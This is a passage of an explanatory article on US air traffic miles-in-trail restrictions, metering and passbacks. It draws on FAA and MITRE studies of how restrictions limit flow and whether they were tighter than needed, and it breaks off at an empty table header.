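# Miles-in-trail restrictions and time-based metering: two ways to slow a flow of traffic, and what they suggest for pacing AI agents

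## What is a miles-in-trail restriction, and how does it limit traffic?

A miles-in-trail restriction requires successive aircraft in a stream to cross a named point at least a stated number of nautical miles apart. Air traffic authorities issue one when more aircraft are heading for an airport or a piece of airspace than it can handle. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control and issues these restrictions. They are the most frequently issued of the measures that bring demand back within capacity, according to *Modeling Weather Impact on Airport Arrival Miles-in-Trail Restrictions* (2013). "20 MIT" means at least twenty nautical miles between one aircraft and the next. A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometers, and a knot is one nautical mile an hour.

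The FAA also slows traffic with time-based metering, in which a computer assigns each aircraft a time to cross the congested point and controllers delay the aircraft only as much as that time requires. Both methods are throttles, or rules that limit how fast users reach a limited resource. The FAA has used them side by side for more than twenty years, so aviation is a useful case for anyone designing a throttle for something else. One possible use is pacing AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or calling outside services.

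### Who directs aircraft, and who directs flows

Several facilities control an airliner in turn during a flight. A tower handles it at the airport, a terminal radar facility (TRACON) handles it as it climbs, and a center handles it at high altitude. The order reverses on the way down. The FAA's *Air Traffic by the Numbers* (2025) lists 25 centers (four of them combined with other facilities) and 146 TRACONs, most of which share a building with a tower. In fiscal year 2024, these facilities handled about 16.1 million flights on instrument flight plans. During the busy hours of one peak day, July 25, 2024, an average of 5,500 such flights were in the air at once.

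A center covers a large region, which the FAA splits into sectors. Within a sector, a controller separates and directs individual aircraft. A traffic manager regulates the flows between facilities and decides on restrictions. *The Miles-in-Trail Impact Assessment Capability* (Ostwald, Topiwala and DeArmon, 2006), a paper from the MITRE Corporation, which does research for the FAA, describes this work as more strategic than the controller's. Under the FAA's *Chapter 18. Traffic Management National, Center, and Terminal*, traffic managers choose the measures and controllers carry them out, so a traffic manager sets the number of miles between aircraft and controllers produce the gap.

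Every center and some terminal facilities have a traffic management unit. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*, the Air Traffic Control System Command Center has final authority over any measure that one facility asks of another. A unit can still adjust traffic inside its own facility, for instance by ordering a few extra miles between aircraft that pass from one sector to the next.

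Controllers must still keep aircraft safely apart when a miles-in-trail restriction is in effect. The standard minimum between aircraft en route is five nautical miles, according to NBAA, the trade association for business aviation. Controllers must maintain it at all times between all the aircraft in their sector, including those on crossing routes. A miles-in-trail restriction covers only one stream at one point, so a jet can follow the aircraft ahead at the required 20 miles and still be on course to pass too close to another aircraft.

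The five-mile separation rule applies whether or not a miles-in-trail restriction is in effect, and the software that NASA engineers built for controllers handles the two separately. In June 2004 Tech Briefs, a NASA magazine, described a program by Steven Green and Heinz Erzberger that proposes changes of course, speed or altitude to meet a spacing requirement. A separate program, a conflict probe, looks up to 20 minutes ahead to check whether the proposed change would bring the aircraft too close to another. The FAA's 2025 fact book lists losses of standard separation (679 across all centers in fiscal 2024) as a safety metric, in a different chapter from its traffic management measures.

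### Reading a real restriction

Ostwald and colleagues distinguish arrival restrictions, which protect an airport, from en route restrictions, which protect a sector or a fix (a named point used for navigation). Departure restrictions protect a departure fix or route. Traffic managers also use restrictions to space out aircraft that arrive in bunches and to make room where streams merge. If aircraft in one stream fly 20 miles apart, a controller can fit a merging aircraft into each gap with 10 miles ahead of it and 10 behind.

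*Development of Miles-in-Trail Passback Restrictions for Air Traffic Management* (Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco, 2014) reproduces a restriction that the FAA published on July 3, 2012. The restriction is terse, and every entry serves a purpose.

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CAN1 | The route: CAN_1_East, a ready-made detour for eastbound traffic from the FAA's "Playbook" of such routes |
| 15:45-03:00 UTC | The hours in force: 10:45 in the morning to 10 at night, local time at the fix |
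| ABR | The constraint point, meaning the place whose capacity the restriction protects: here the fix at Aberdeen, South Dakota |
| 40MIT | The spacing: at least 40 nautical miles between successive aircraft |
| ZMP | The facility that asks for the spacing: Minneapolis Center, whose airspace contains Aberdeen |
| ZDV | The facility that has to provide it: Denver Center, which hands the aircraft over |
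| JETS | The aircraft it applies to |
| Reason: Vol Enrt Sctr | The cause: too much traffic volume in an en route sector |

Minneapolis Center had a crowded sector and asked Denver Center to space eastbound jets 40 miles apart at the Aberdeen fix for a little over eleven hours. Ostwald and colleagues explain that every such order must specify the place, the period and the spacing, while limiting it to certain altitudes or aircraft is optional. This order named no destination airport because the crowding was in a sector, so any jet on the route had to comply, whatever its destination.

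The congestion was in Minneapolis Center's airspace, but controllers at Denver Center had to relieve it. When a facility in Denver's position cannot absorb all the delay, it can ask the next facility upstream to restrict traffic as well, which the FAA calls a passback.

The FAA now requires more coordination for larger miles-in-trail restrictions. Two facilities can agree on ten miles or less for up to four hours, provided they log the restriction and the reason. Anything above ten miles needs the Command Center's approval. From 25 miles up, the requesting facility must also mark out the constrained area in shared software so that the Command Center can see which flights the restriction would affect. From 40 miles up, the highest tier, the facility must also hold a conference with the Command Center and give its own general manager the reason. The FAA also instructs traffic managers to use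 the least restrictive method available. Some of these requirements already existed around the time of the Aberdeen order. The FAA's *TMIs of 25 MIT or Greater* (2013), a notice of a rule change, added only that facilities must log the name of the marked-out area, because omitting it had led to extra coordination.

The Aberdeen order specifies no flight numbers, crossing times or hourly rate, although its purpose was to limit the rate. The rate depends on how fast the jets fly and how well the controllers can open the gaps.

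### How controllers open the gap

A controller has three main ways to put distance between two aircraft: slow the second one, lengthen its path, or have it circle in a holding pattern. Controllers usually lengthen the path by vectoring, which means turning the aircraft off its route and later turning it back.

Slowing an aircraft widens the gap ahead of it only gradually. Suppose two jets fly at 450 knots, ten miles apart, and the restriction is 20 miles. If the controller slows the second jet by 30 knots, the gap grows by half a mile a minute. Adding the missing ten miles takes 20 minutes, during which the second jet flies 140 miles. The controller can direct the jet only while it is inside the sector, and it may leave before the gap is wide enough. If the second jet is a faster type and starts 20 knots faster than the one ahead, the same 30-knot reduction makes it only ten knots slower,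 and adding ten miles takes an hour.

In a 2000 paper that Ostwald and colleagues quote, Green wrote that speed control can fine-tune spacing but is "often too little to establish spacing". This is because aircraft differ in performance and the range within a sector is limited, he wrote.

Vectoring is quicker than slowing down. If the second jet flies out at 30 degrees to its route and comes back at the same angle, it flies ten extra miles over about 65 miles of route, less than half the distance that slowing down took. Ostwald and colleagues plotted the tracks of aircraft that landed at Chicago's O'Hare airport in one hour of April 2, 2004, when several neighboring centers had restrictions in force. The paths bend in several places, and the researchers thought the likely cause was controllers creating the required spacing.

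When several aircraft are bunched together, the delay adds up. Suppose five jets are flying at 450 knots, each ten miles behind the last, and a 20-mile restriction is imposed. The first is unaffected. The second has to drop back ten miles, the third 20, the fourth 30 and the fifth 40, which delays the fifth by more than five minutes. The delay keeps growing down the line until a natural gap in the traffic absorbs it. Controllers may be able to delay the second aircraft enough with small turns, but they may have to put the tenth in a holding pattern.

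Aircraft still on the ground are easier to handle because they can leave later. IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists speed control, vectoring and spaced-out departures as the most common ways to meet a miles-in-trail restriction.

### From miles to aircraft per hour

The rate follows from one division. Two aircraft that fly at the same speed and a fixed distance apart cross a given point at an interval equal to the distance divided by the speed. Turn that over and the result is the largest number that can cross in an hour:

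aircraft per hour = ground speed in knots / spacing in nautical miles

At 480 knots, a 20-mile restriction allows 24 aircraft an hour, or one every two and a half minutes. At 400 knots, the same restriction allows 20, or one every three minutes. Ostwald and colleagues use the same calculation to convert ten-mile spacing at 400 knots into ten flights per quarter of an hour. They needed a rough test of whether an arrival fix was busy, and they say that traffic managers do not work this way.

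The table gives the ceiling for some common values.

| Spacing (nautical miles) | At 400 knots | At 450 knots | At 480 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 an hour | 45 an hour | 48 an hour |
| 15 | 26.7 | 30 | 32 |
| 20 | 20 | 22.5 | 24 |
| 30 | 13.3 | 15 | 16 |
| 40 | 10 | 11.3 | 12 |

The number of aircraft that a miles-in-trail restriction allows through each hour depends on their ground speed, which changes with the wind. Jets that fly at 450 knots in still air have a ground speed of 400 knots against a 50-knot headwind and 500 knots with a 50-knot tailwind. The same 20-mile restriction therefore allows 20 jets an hour in the first case and 25 in the second.

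Equal increases in spacing also don't reduce the rate equally, because the rate is speed divided by spacing. At 450 knots, going from 15 to 20 miles cuts the rate from 30 aircraft an hour to 22.5, while going from 30 to 35 miles cuts it by only about two. Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco's model rounds its recommended spacings down to a multiple of five miles, and the examples in Ostwald and colleagues also move in fives. With those increments, a traffic manager who wants 26 jets an hour at 450 knots has to choose between 15 miles, which lets through up to 30, and 20 miles, which lets through 22 or 23.

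These figures are all maximum rates for a steady stream. A restriction sets the gap between each aircraft and the next regardless of the hourly total, so it can cause delay even when the total is low. NBAA gives the example of a 30-mile restriction on ten aircraft that leave the three Washington-area airports in an hour by the same high-altitude route, and calls the resulting delays considerable. At 450 knots, a 30-mile gap allows 15 aircraft an hour, so ten would pass without delay if they were evenly spaced. If all ten are ready at once, they must go four minutes apart, and the last waits 36 minutes. Slower speeds in the climb would lengthen the wait.

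The opposite can also happen, when restrictions on several streams still leave too many aircraft where the streams meet. Ostwald and colleagues work through a case at O'Hare with a prototype planning tool. Three streams feed one of the airport's four arrival fixes, which by rule of thumb can take about nine aircraft per quarter hour. The traffic manager tries 15 miles on the busiest stream and 30 miles on each of the other two. At 450 knots, these restrictions would let through up to 60 aircraft an hour, or 15 per quarter hour, so the fix stays within its limit only while some streams carry less traffic than their restrictions allow. In this case, the restrictions bring demand close to an acceptable level for the first two hours but fall short in two later periods. The traffic manager goes ahead with them, expecting to watch demand and adjust.

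### What happens as aircraft slow down

A miles-in-trail restriction fixes the distance between aircraft at one place, and past that place the distance changes with their speed. If two jets cross a center's boundary 20 miles apart at 480 knots and slow down at the same points on the way to the airport, the second passes every point two and a half minutes after the first. In that time a jet flies 20 miles at 480 knots, 12.5 miles at 300 knots and 10 miles at 240 knots, so the distance between them shrinks as they slow down.

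The flow is still 24 aircraft an hour at each point. But if controllers had to keep the aircraft 20 miles apart all the way down, only 12 an hour could pass where they fly at 240 knots. So a traffic manager who wants ten miles between aircraft at that speed has to order 20 miles between them earlier, where they fly at 480 knots. To judge how much a restriction limits traffic, you need to know where it applies and how fast the aircraft are flying there, as well as the number of miles.

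Minutes-in-trail restrictions avoid the problem by stating the gap as time. The hourly rate is then 60 divided by the number of minutes, so three minutes in trail allows 20 aircraft an hour at any speed. According to the FAA, traffic managers normally use minutes where there is no radar, where aircraft are about to enter airspace without radar, or where they need extra room to steer around storms. The first two cases make sense because a controller without radar cannot see how many miles apart two aircraft are but can still compare the times at which they pass a fix.

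Altitude also matters. 123ATC's *Miles-in-Trail*, an older copy of an entry in the FAA's glossary for pilots and controllers, defines the mileage as a distance between aircraft normally in the same altitude band and on the same route or to the same destination. 123ATC's *Minutes-in-Trail* says the time-based version is more likely to apply regardless of altitude. This makes sense because aircraft at different heights often fly at different ground speeds, so a single mileage would put different amounts of time between them, while a restriction in minutes keeps the interval the same.

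Miles-in-trail and minutes-in-trail restrictions can be modeled in similar ways. Wang, Wanke and Wieland (2004), in *Modeling Time and Space Metering of Flights in the National Airspace System*, handle both with one mathematical model. Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco note that their method would also work for minutes, because it already calculates in time. Minutes-in-trail is still quite different from time-based metering, because it sets one minimum gap for every pair of aircraft in the stream, whereas metering gives each aircraft its own crossing time.

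### How many restrictions there are

The best public count of miles-in-trail restrictions uses data from 2004. Ostwald and colleagues found about 485 restrictions a day in the FAA's traffic management log for January to early May of that year, and the consultancy Metron Aviation separately counted 480 a day for May. Almost 86% of the restrictions in the log applied only to flights bound for a named airport, unlike the Aberdeen order.

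Eight destination airports accounted for more than 60% of the restrictions and fifteen for almost 80%, with O'Hare the most frequent. One problem can lead to several restrictions, however, so these figures don't show how many problems there were. In the O'Hare planning example, one crowded arrival fix led to three restrictions, one for each stream.

No count of miles-in-trail restrictions for 2024 to 2026 appears to be public. For fiscal 2024, the FAA's fact book reports 765 ground delay programs and 1,439 ground stops at the 30 main airports, both of which hold flights at their departure airports. It also reports 186 airspace flow programs, which assign departure times to flights bound for a congested stretch of airspace, and 30,021 cases of airborne holding. It gives no figure for miles-in-trail restrictions, though the FAA presumably has one, since its rules require the Command Center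 to keep a database of them for statistical analysis.

The 2004 figure is not a reliable estimate of the current daily number. The FAA's *Section 1. General*, part of its order for controllers, now requires facilities to use the agency's metering system in preference to miles-in-trail "to the maximum extent feasible". That could well have reduced the daily number, but the published statistics do not show whether it has.

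## Are miles-in-trail restrictions tighter than they need to be?

A miles-in-trail restriction is tighter than it needs to be if a smaller spacing or a shorter duration would have protected the constraint point just as well. In data from 2004, restrictions at two large American airports appear to have been tighter than needed for much of the time they were in force, at least if only the runway and the arrival fix needed protection. The extra flying time that researchers could measure was only about half a minute per flight, but they did not measure delay on the ground.

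Most of this evidence comes from a 2006 paper by Ostwald and colleagues, which compares restrictions with traffic at O'Hare and Los Angeles and reports results from several earlier studies.

### How a restriction can leave a runway idle

A restriction can delay bunched aircraft even when the hourly total is low, as with the Washington departures. At an arrival airport, the runway may sit idle during the delay, and that time can't be recovered. Suppose six jets approach an airport at 450 knots, closely bunched, with nothing behind them for half an hour. The runway can take one every two minutes. A 15-mile restriction puts the jets two minutes apart, so the last lands 10 minutes after the first. A 30-mile restriction puts them four minutes apart, so the last lands 20 minutes after the first, and the runway is idle for about half of that time.

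The FAA's Free Flight Program, which brought new traffic management tools into service, reported this effect in December 2003, writing that restrictions "can unnecessarily starve the runway" (quoted by Ostwald and colleagues). The program looked at periods between May 2002 and October 2003 when a restriction was in force but demand was below the airport arrival rate, the airport's stated landing capacity. If the restrictions were harmless, landings in these periods should have roughly matched the forecasts. On average, they fell only slightly short, but under larger restrictions the shortfall grew to more than 0.5 aircraft per quarter hour.

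That is a little over two landings an hour. In the O'Hare planning example, where the airport could accept 25 aircraft per quarter hour, a shortfall of that size would be about 2% of capacity. The missing aircraft presumably landed later, so the shortfall represents delay rather than lost flights. It is hard to tell how much of it the restrictions caused, because traffic managers probably order larger spacings when conditions are difficult, and difficult conditions delay aircraft anyway. Ostwald and colleagues add that some of the restrictions may have been in place to help arrival sectors or to merge streams.

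The complaint was already several years old by then. In 1996, Solomos and Cooper, also of MITRE, studied restrictions on traffic reaching O'Hare from the southeast and concluded that the airport might have unused arrival capacity if the restrictions stayed as they were. Ostwald and colleagues cite the study and say the situation had probably changed since, but they analyzed the same southeastern flow.

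### How often a looser restriction might have been enough

Ostwald and colleagues wanted to know how often traffic managers could have ordered less spacing, or ended a restriction sooner, with a better planning tool. They picked April 2 and September 1, 2004, for O'Hare, and March 16 and June 24 of the same year for Los Angeles. All four days had good weather and long periods of miles-in-trail restrictions. They avoided days with a ground stop or a ground delay program, because holding flights at their departure airports would have made it hard to isolate the effect of the restrictions.

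The researchers then divided each day into quarter hours and compared demand, the airport arrival rate and the number of aircraft that landed. They called a restricted quarter hour a "period of opportunity" in either of two situations:

- Demand exceeded the airport arrival rate, but fewer aircraft landed than the rate allowed. The restriction may have held back too many.
- Demand did not exceed the airport arrival rate, so the runway did not need protection.

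A restriction might still have been protecting the arrival fix, so the researchers removed every quarter hour in which nine or more aircraft crossed it. Ten-mile spacing at 400 knots allows ten aircraft per quarter hour, and they set the cutoff one lower to catch periods when the fix was busy for most of the 15 minutes.

The table shows what remained. The flight counts for O'Hare combine the southeastern streams that the researchers followed, three on April 2 and two on September 1.

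| Airport and day | Hours under restriction | Hours of "opportunity" | Share of restricted hours | Share of restricted flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, March 16 | 10.5 | 7.25 | 69% | 47 of 86 (55%) |
| Los Angeles, June 24 | 14.25 | 12.75 | 89% | 88 of 119 (74%) |
| O'Hare, April 2 | 13.5 | 5.75 | 43% | 43 of 319 (13%) |
| O'Hare, September 1 | 9.25 | 4.5 | 49% | 27 of 158 (17%) |

Periods of opportunity made up 64% of the restricted time overall, but the share was much higher for Los Angeles (81%) than for O'Hare (45%).

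The difference is even larger in flights than in hours. At Los Angeles, two thirds of the restricted flights (135 of 205) flew during periods of opportunity. The paper gives the total as 340, apparently because it counted the 135 twice. At O'Hare, the share was only 15%. On April 2, the three O'Hare streams carried about 36 aircraft an hour when the restrictions looked necessary, almost exactly the arrival fix's capacity of nine per quarter hour. In the periods of opportunity, they carried between seven and eight an hour. Traffic managers at O'Hare seem to have left restrictions in force through lulls, when there were few aircraft to delay.

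Ostwald and colleagues take the light traffic as further support for their classification. Their method produced some of the contrast, because they had already moved the quarter hours with a busy fix into the other category. But traffic during the periods of opportunity was far below their cutoff, with no stream averaging more than 6.9 aircraft an hour. At 450 knots, even a 30-mile restriction lets through 15 aircraft an hour, so at these traffic levels it would delay only aircraft that happened to arrive close together.

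These figures are an imperfect measure of whether restrictions are too tight, for two reasons. First, the landing data cover the whole airport, while each restriction covers one stream. If trouble on a different approach kept landings below the airport arrival rate, the method could wrongly blame the restriction on this one. Second, the paper reports both kinds of period together, though they need different remedies. A restriction should require fewer miles if it leaves the runway underused when demand is high, but should end earlier if it stays in force when demand is low. The published figures don't show how common each kind was.

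### How much delay it caused

To measure the effect on flying time, Ostwald and colleagues timed aircraft between two arcs, 250 and 150 nautical miles from the airport. The centers' boundaries lie about 150 miles out, so controllers spacing aircraft for a restriction at the boundary would do much of that work between the arcs. The average trip took 13 to 16 minutes, depending on the stream. The researchers compared flights during periods of opportunity with same-day flights made when no restriction was in force.

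| Stream and day | Flights in periods of opportunity | Difference in average flying time | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, from the north, March 16 | 47 | 31 seconds longer | Yes |
| Los Angeles, from the north, June 24 | 88 | 28 seconds longer | Yes |
| O'Hare, over the fix OKK, April 2 | 22 | 12 seconds longer | No |
| O'Hare, over the fix FWA, April 2 | 10 | 29 seconds longer | No |
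| O'Hare, from Cleveland Center, April 2 | 11 | 15 seconds longer | No |
| O'Hare, over the fix OKK, September 1 | 16 | 36 seconds longer | Yes |
| O'Hare, over the fix FWA, September 1 | 11 | 34 seconds shorter | Yes |

The paper's headline figure of 30 seconds per flight is an average over 151 flights from the two Los Angeles days and the OKK stream on September 1. Ostwald and colleagues left out the three results that were not significant. They also left out the FWA stream on September 1, where flights were faster under the restriction, although their own table marks that difference as significant. Adding it would lower the average to about 25 seconds, and including all seven results would lower it to about 24.

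Including results that are not statistically significant in an average usually makes sense, because small samples can hide a real effect. The ten flights over FWA on April 2 took 29 seconds longer, about the same as at Los Angeles, but ten flights are too few to rule out chance. Whether they are included makes little difference here, because an average of 24 or 30 extra seconds is minor for a single flight. For the 135 Los Angeles flights, the extra flying time adds up to about 65 minutes over two days.

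The restrictions may not have caused all of that. The researchers call them the most likely cause but say different winds could have contributed. Time of day could matter too. The restricted and unrestricted quarter hours together cover the full 24 hours, so the comparison group includes flights in the middle of the night, when controllers have less other traffic to steer aircraft around.

But the method misses some of the delay that restrictions cause. A flight may lose time before it reaches the outer arc, because centers often ask their own neighbors to space traffic too. It may also lose time before takeoff. In the O'Hare planning example, the prototype tool predicted that 44 flights would need an average delay of one minute at OKK, and that one flight would need about nine minutes. Every flight on the tool's list was still on the ground. If they had waited at their departure airports,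 the researchers would have recorded no extra flying time for them. Ostwald and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the total delay, in the air and on the ground, to future work.

An earlier study by Meyers and colleagues (2005) of Metron Aviation found a larger effect. Flights under an en route or arrival restriction had 1.1 minutes more en route delay than flights under none. Ostwald and colleagues, who report this result, note that factors other than the restrictions may explain some of the difference. Restrictions mostly apply to flights bound for the busiest airports, and those flights would probably be delayed more anyway. The 1.1 minutes also covers all restrictions, including those traffic managers needed, so we can't tell from it how much delay came from excess spacing.

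MITRE did its analysis because the FAA was preparing a case for funding a package of new software. MITRE estimated the benefits of one part of that package, a tool its own staff had designed for testing restrictions. That is a reason to read the 64% as the paper presents it, as an estimate of the share of restricted time in which a better tool might have helped, rather than the share that was wasted. The researchers also describe the analysis as limited, since it covers two airports and two days at each.

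### Whether controllers deliver the spacing

The effect of a miles-in-trail restriction depends on the gaps that controllers actually produce. *A Study of Chicago O'Hare's March 2005 Restrictions Using an MIT Analysis Tool* (White, 2005) is described in its abstract as a "limited analysis". According to Ostwald and colleagues, that study estimated compliance at about 85%, and Metron Aviation found about the same. Both studies counted a gap as compliant if it was at least as large as the restriction required.

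This shows that controllers generally follow restrictions, but it is weak evidence of whether they leave too much space between aircraft. Under a 20-mile restriction, gaps of 21 miles and 60 miles both count as compliant. Controllers don't cause some of the large gaps, because aircraft in light traffic are often far apart anyway.

But a minimum does give controllers a reason to leave some margin. Suppose a controller's gaps follow a bell curve around the intended distance, with a standard deviation of two miles. If the controller aims for 20 miles, half of the gaps will be too small. For 85% of them to reach 20 miles, the controller has to aim for about 22. At 450 knots, that reduces the flow from 22.5 aircraft an hour to a little over 20. The two-mile figure is an assumption, but any variation gives the controller a reason to aim above the minimum, which reduces the flow. This margin comes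 on top of any extra miles the traffic manager has already added to be safe.

### What a restriction may protect besides the runway

A restriction that looks unnecessary at the runway can still be useful elsewhere. *Modeling Weather Impact on Airport Arrival Miles-in-Trail Restrictions* describes the purpose of the spacing as a safe and orderly flow within the stream, which is a broader aim than filling a runway. For instance, controllers may need the gaps to merge another stream. Ostwald and colleagues recognize this and say that even a good planning tool would not remove the need for restrictions that smooth out bunched traffic. Their check on the arrival fix addresses part of the problem, but they did not check how busy the en route sectors were.

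The limit in those sectors is often how much work one controller can do. The *National Sector Survey*, part of a study of how airlines would benefit from sending messages to pilots by data link, drew on interviews with traffic management staff at 19 centers. The interviewers asked about sectors that regularly had too many aircraft and congested radio frequencies, and that needed help to keep traffic moving safely. The survey's examples of such help include miles-in-trail restrictions, reroutes and extra staff to assist the controller. A controller gives most instructions by voice over a shared frequency, so each additional aircraft takes up some of the talking time. Landing counts at an airport a few hundred miles away would not show that the frequency was full.

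A restriction that names a destination airport, as most in the 2004 log did, can still be meant to relieve an overloaded sector, because the named airport only identifies which flights must comply. For example, a traffic manager could restrict the O'Hare traffic through a sector because it is the largest stream there, even if O'Hare has room.

Sector workload is a less convincing explanation for restrictions that stayed in force while a stream carried two or three aircraft an hour. Such a stream adds little to anyone's workload, though the sector may have been busy with other traffic. Without sector counts for those days, we can't tell how many of the periods of opportunity had a good reason.

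Staffing could also have changed how much spacing is needed since 2004. *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality of Interacting Air Traffic* (2025) cites FAA data indicating that the US system has only 72% of the fully certified controllers it requires. A facility short of controllers may have to combine sectors or work without assistants, which reduces the number of aircraft it can safely accept. It could then need spacing that would be excessive with a full staff.

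### Why traffic managers err on the side of caution

Ostwald and colleagues say that traffic managers often set restrictions conservatively, with more miles or longer periods than they might choose if they could test the effects first. At the time of the study, managers had no tool for testing them. They could see a forecast of demand at an airport or a fix, but they had to judge from experience how a restriction of 15 or 20 miles on a particular stream would change it.

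Experience is an unreliable guide to spacing because a restriction that is too tight is harder to notice than one that is too loose. If a restriction is too loose, a sector or fix fills up, controllers put aircraft in holding patterns, and everyone involved knows within minutes. When some flights arrive half a minute late because the restriction is too tight, the day still looks like a success. A traffic manager who orders 20 miles and has a quiet afternoon doesn't learn whether 15 would have worked. The natural choice for the next similar day is 20 again, which probably keeps spacings larger than they need to be.

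Spacing is usually set in steps of five miles, which can add to this. If the ideal spacing is between 15 and 20 miles, a traffic manager who is worried about overload will pick 20.

The two mistakes also do unequal harm, because an overloaded sector is a safety problem, while a few unused places in a stream cause some delay. Suppose a traffic manager is unsure how many aircraft a sector will be able to handle, and each aircraft too many does nine times as much harm as each place left empty. If *p* is the chance that the next aircraft is one too many, letting it in does an expected harm of 9 × *p*, and keeping it out does an expected harm of 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one in ten, so the manager should stop letting in aircraft at that point. The sector will then have had room for more aircraft about nine times out of ten.

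The ratio of nine is made up, but the same reasoning applies to the MITRE results. A restriction that looks too tight in hindsight may still have been sensible given what the traffic manager knew. Ostwald and colleagues compared the restrictions with what happened, not with the forecasts the managers had at the time, so their results don't show that the managers were too cautious.

This argument works better for the number of miles than for the number of hours. A traffic manager who sees that traffic has thinned out can end a restriction early, although ending it and reimposing it if traffic picks up both take some coordination between facilities. At O'Hare, ending the restrictions during lulls would have helped only 43 flights on April 2 and 27 on September 1, so managers may not have thought it worth the trouble. That explanation is weaker at Los Angeles, where most of the restricted flights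 flew during periods of opportunity.

### Whether better information would help

MITRE's answer was the prototype tool from the O'Hare planning example, which lets traffic managers compare different spacings, start times and end times before they impose a restriction. Ostwald and colleagues hypothesized that this would reduce the number, length and size of restrictions, but they did not test whether traffic managers who used the tool would order smaller spacings.

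*A Concept of Use for an Initial Integrated Impact Assessment Capability*, from a related MITRE project, describes a prototype that models reroutes, altitude restrictions and miles-in-trail restrictions together. The prototype mainly measures flight delay and the number of aircraft in each sector. The sector counts would help a traffic manager tell whether a restriction is protecting an overloaded sector.

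Some evidence suggests that better information leads to looser restrictions. Los Angeles Center reduced the restrictions it placed on one neighbor after it began using the Traffic Management Advisor, an early metering tool. But the MITRE researchers chose Los Angeles partly because it already had that tool, and it still had the larger share of restricted time that looked unnecessary. They did not compare the airport before and after the tool arrived, so this only suggests that traffic managers can remain cautious out of habit even when they have better information.

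These measurements are about twenty years old, and no study from 2020 to 2026 appears to have repeated them. Part of the difficulty is that staff at each facility type restrictions into the FAA's log by hand, sometimes late, and facilities word the same kind of restriction differently. Before judging whether a restriction was necessary, a researcher has to work out when it was in force and which aircraft it covered.

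## What happens when a restriction is passed upstream?

A passback is a request for centers upstream to help meet a miles-in-trail restriction. It can move delay from a crowded sector to a departure gate several hundred miles away. In a NASA simulation based on four hours of real traffic, passbacks that left no slack between boundaries raised the delay from a restriction by about half. The best passbacks the researchers found lowered that delay slightly. There is much less evidence on how much delay passbacks cause in daily operations.

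### From Chicago to the departure gate

In the O'Hare planning example, the traffic manager at Chicago Center settles on 15 miles between aircraft at the fix OKK and 30 miles at the fix FWA, both of which belong to Indianapolis Center. Indianapolis must then create those gaps, partly in traffic it receives from Washington and Atlanta Centers. According to Ostwald and colleagues, before passing the restrictions on to those centers, the Indianapolis traffic manager would consider whether Indianapolis can absorb the delay itself and whether it can fit its own departures into the streams.

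Most of the predicted delays are about a minute, which a controller can produce with a small turn. But one flight, American Airlines 525, has to lose about nine minutes. At 450 knots, that is 67.5 miles of flying. If a controller slowed the jet by 30 knots, it would have to fly about 945 miles to lose that much time. Vectoring it out at 30 degrees and back again would take about 435 miles of route. The remaining options are a holding pattern or a later takeoff. Because the aircraft is still on the ground, Indianapolis can ask Washington Center to delay its takeoff by some of the nine minutes.

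Indianapolis Center also handles departures to Chicago from Indianapolis, Cincinnati and Dayton. A 15-mile restriction allows 30 aircraft an hour past OKK at 450 knots. If ten of those aircraft take off from airports inside the center, only 20 an hour can come from upstream, so upstream traffic has to arrive 22.5 miles apart. If it arrives 15 miles apart instead, it fills every place, and Indianapolis has to keep its own departures on the ground or turn passing aircraft off their routes to let them in.

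Washington Center would then face the same decision about its own traffic. It could hold flights at its airports, delay aircraft in the air, or ask its neighbors for help. The chain ends when a facility can absorb the remaining delay, which is often easiest with flights that have not taken off. Ostwald and colleagues wrote this hypothetical example to explain their planned tool.

An aircraft at the gate burns little fuel and takes up none of an en route controller's time, so the ground is an attractive place for delay. But a traffic manager has to impose that delay early, when the forecast is less certain. If the congestion clears sooner than expected, an aircraft in a holding pattern near the airport can use the freed capacity, while a flight still at a gate 500 miles away can't. The FAA gives this as a reason for planned holding when the weather is about to improve.

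The FAA's rules discourage facilities from passing on delay they could handle themselves. A facility must consider internal options before it asks for help, and tell the Command Center what it has done or considered and what effects its request might have elsewhere. A center must also contact the Command Center if a restriction within its own area may lead to further restrictions.

### Why the required spacing grows

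When two streams merge, their hourly rates add up. Since the rate is speed divided by spacing, two streams at the same speed obey a simple rule:

1 / spacing after the merge = 1 / spacing in stream A + 1 / spacing in stream B

If two equally busy streams merge and aircraft must be at least 20 miles apart afterward, each stream needs 40 miles between aircraft before the merge. Aircraft from the two streams alternate at the merge, so each gap must leave room for one from the other stream.

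Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco used this case to check their model of passbacks. They simulated ten aircraft from San Francisco and ten from Los Angeles. One aircraft left each city every minute, and the two streams merged on the way to the Aberdeen fix in South Dakota. With a 20-mile restriction at Aberdeen, the model produced an average of 40 miles on each stream, as it should.

The spacing doubles again at every earlier merge of two equal streams. If each of the 40-mile streams forms from two others, the aircraft in those must be 80 miles apart. At 450 knots, the four outer streams carry 5.6 aircraft an hour each, which adds up to the 22.5 an hour that the 20-mile restriction allows. A modest limit at the constraint point can therefore require very large spacing far upstream.

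However, large spacings cause unnecessary delay when traffic is uneven. Suppose two jets in one of the outer streams fly ten miles apart and the other three streams are empty. The constraint point requires 20 miles, so the second jet needs to drop back only ten miles, a delay of 80 seconds at 450 knots. Under the 80-mile passback, it has to drop back 70 miles and loses more than nine minutes. The extra distance leaves room for aircraft from the other streams, even though there are none.

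Restrictions also get more oversight as their distances grow. Two facilities can agree on a ten-mile limit between themselves. Upstream of two merges of equal streams, that limit becomes a 40-mile passback, which falls in the FAA's highest tier of review.

### When one stream is busier than the other

Traffic managers have often set passbacks as if the streams feeding a fix carried equal traffic, though they rarely do. *Miles-in-trail with passback restrictions for use in air traffic management*, NASA's patent for Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco's method, describes the earlier practice of doubling the required spacing when two streams merge. If Aberdeen needed 15 miles, managers generally assumed that each of the two streams feeding it needed 30, however many aircraft each carried.

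In their second test, Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco kept the ten Los Angeles departures a minute apart but had the San Francisco flights leave every two minutes. The best order at Aberdeen is then one aircraft from San Francisco followed by two from Los Angeles, repeated until the Los Angeles flights run out and only San Francisco flights remain. All 20 aircraft cross Aberdeen 20 miles apart, but the gaps within each stream vary.

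| Stream | Gaps needed | Total miles | Average over ten aircraft | Recommended passback (rounded down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
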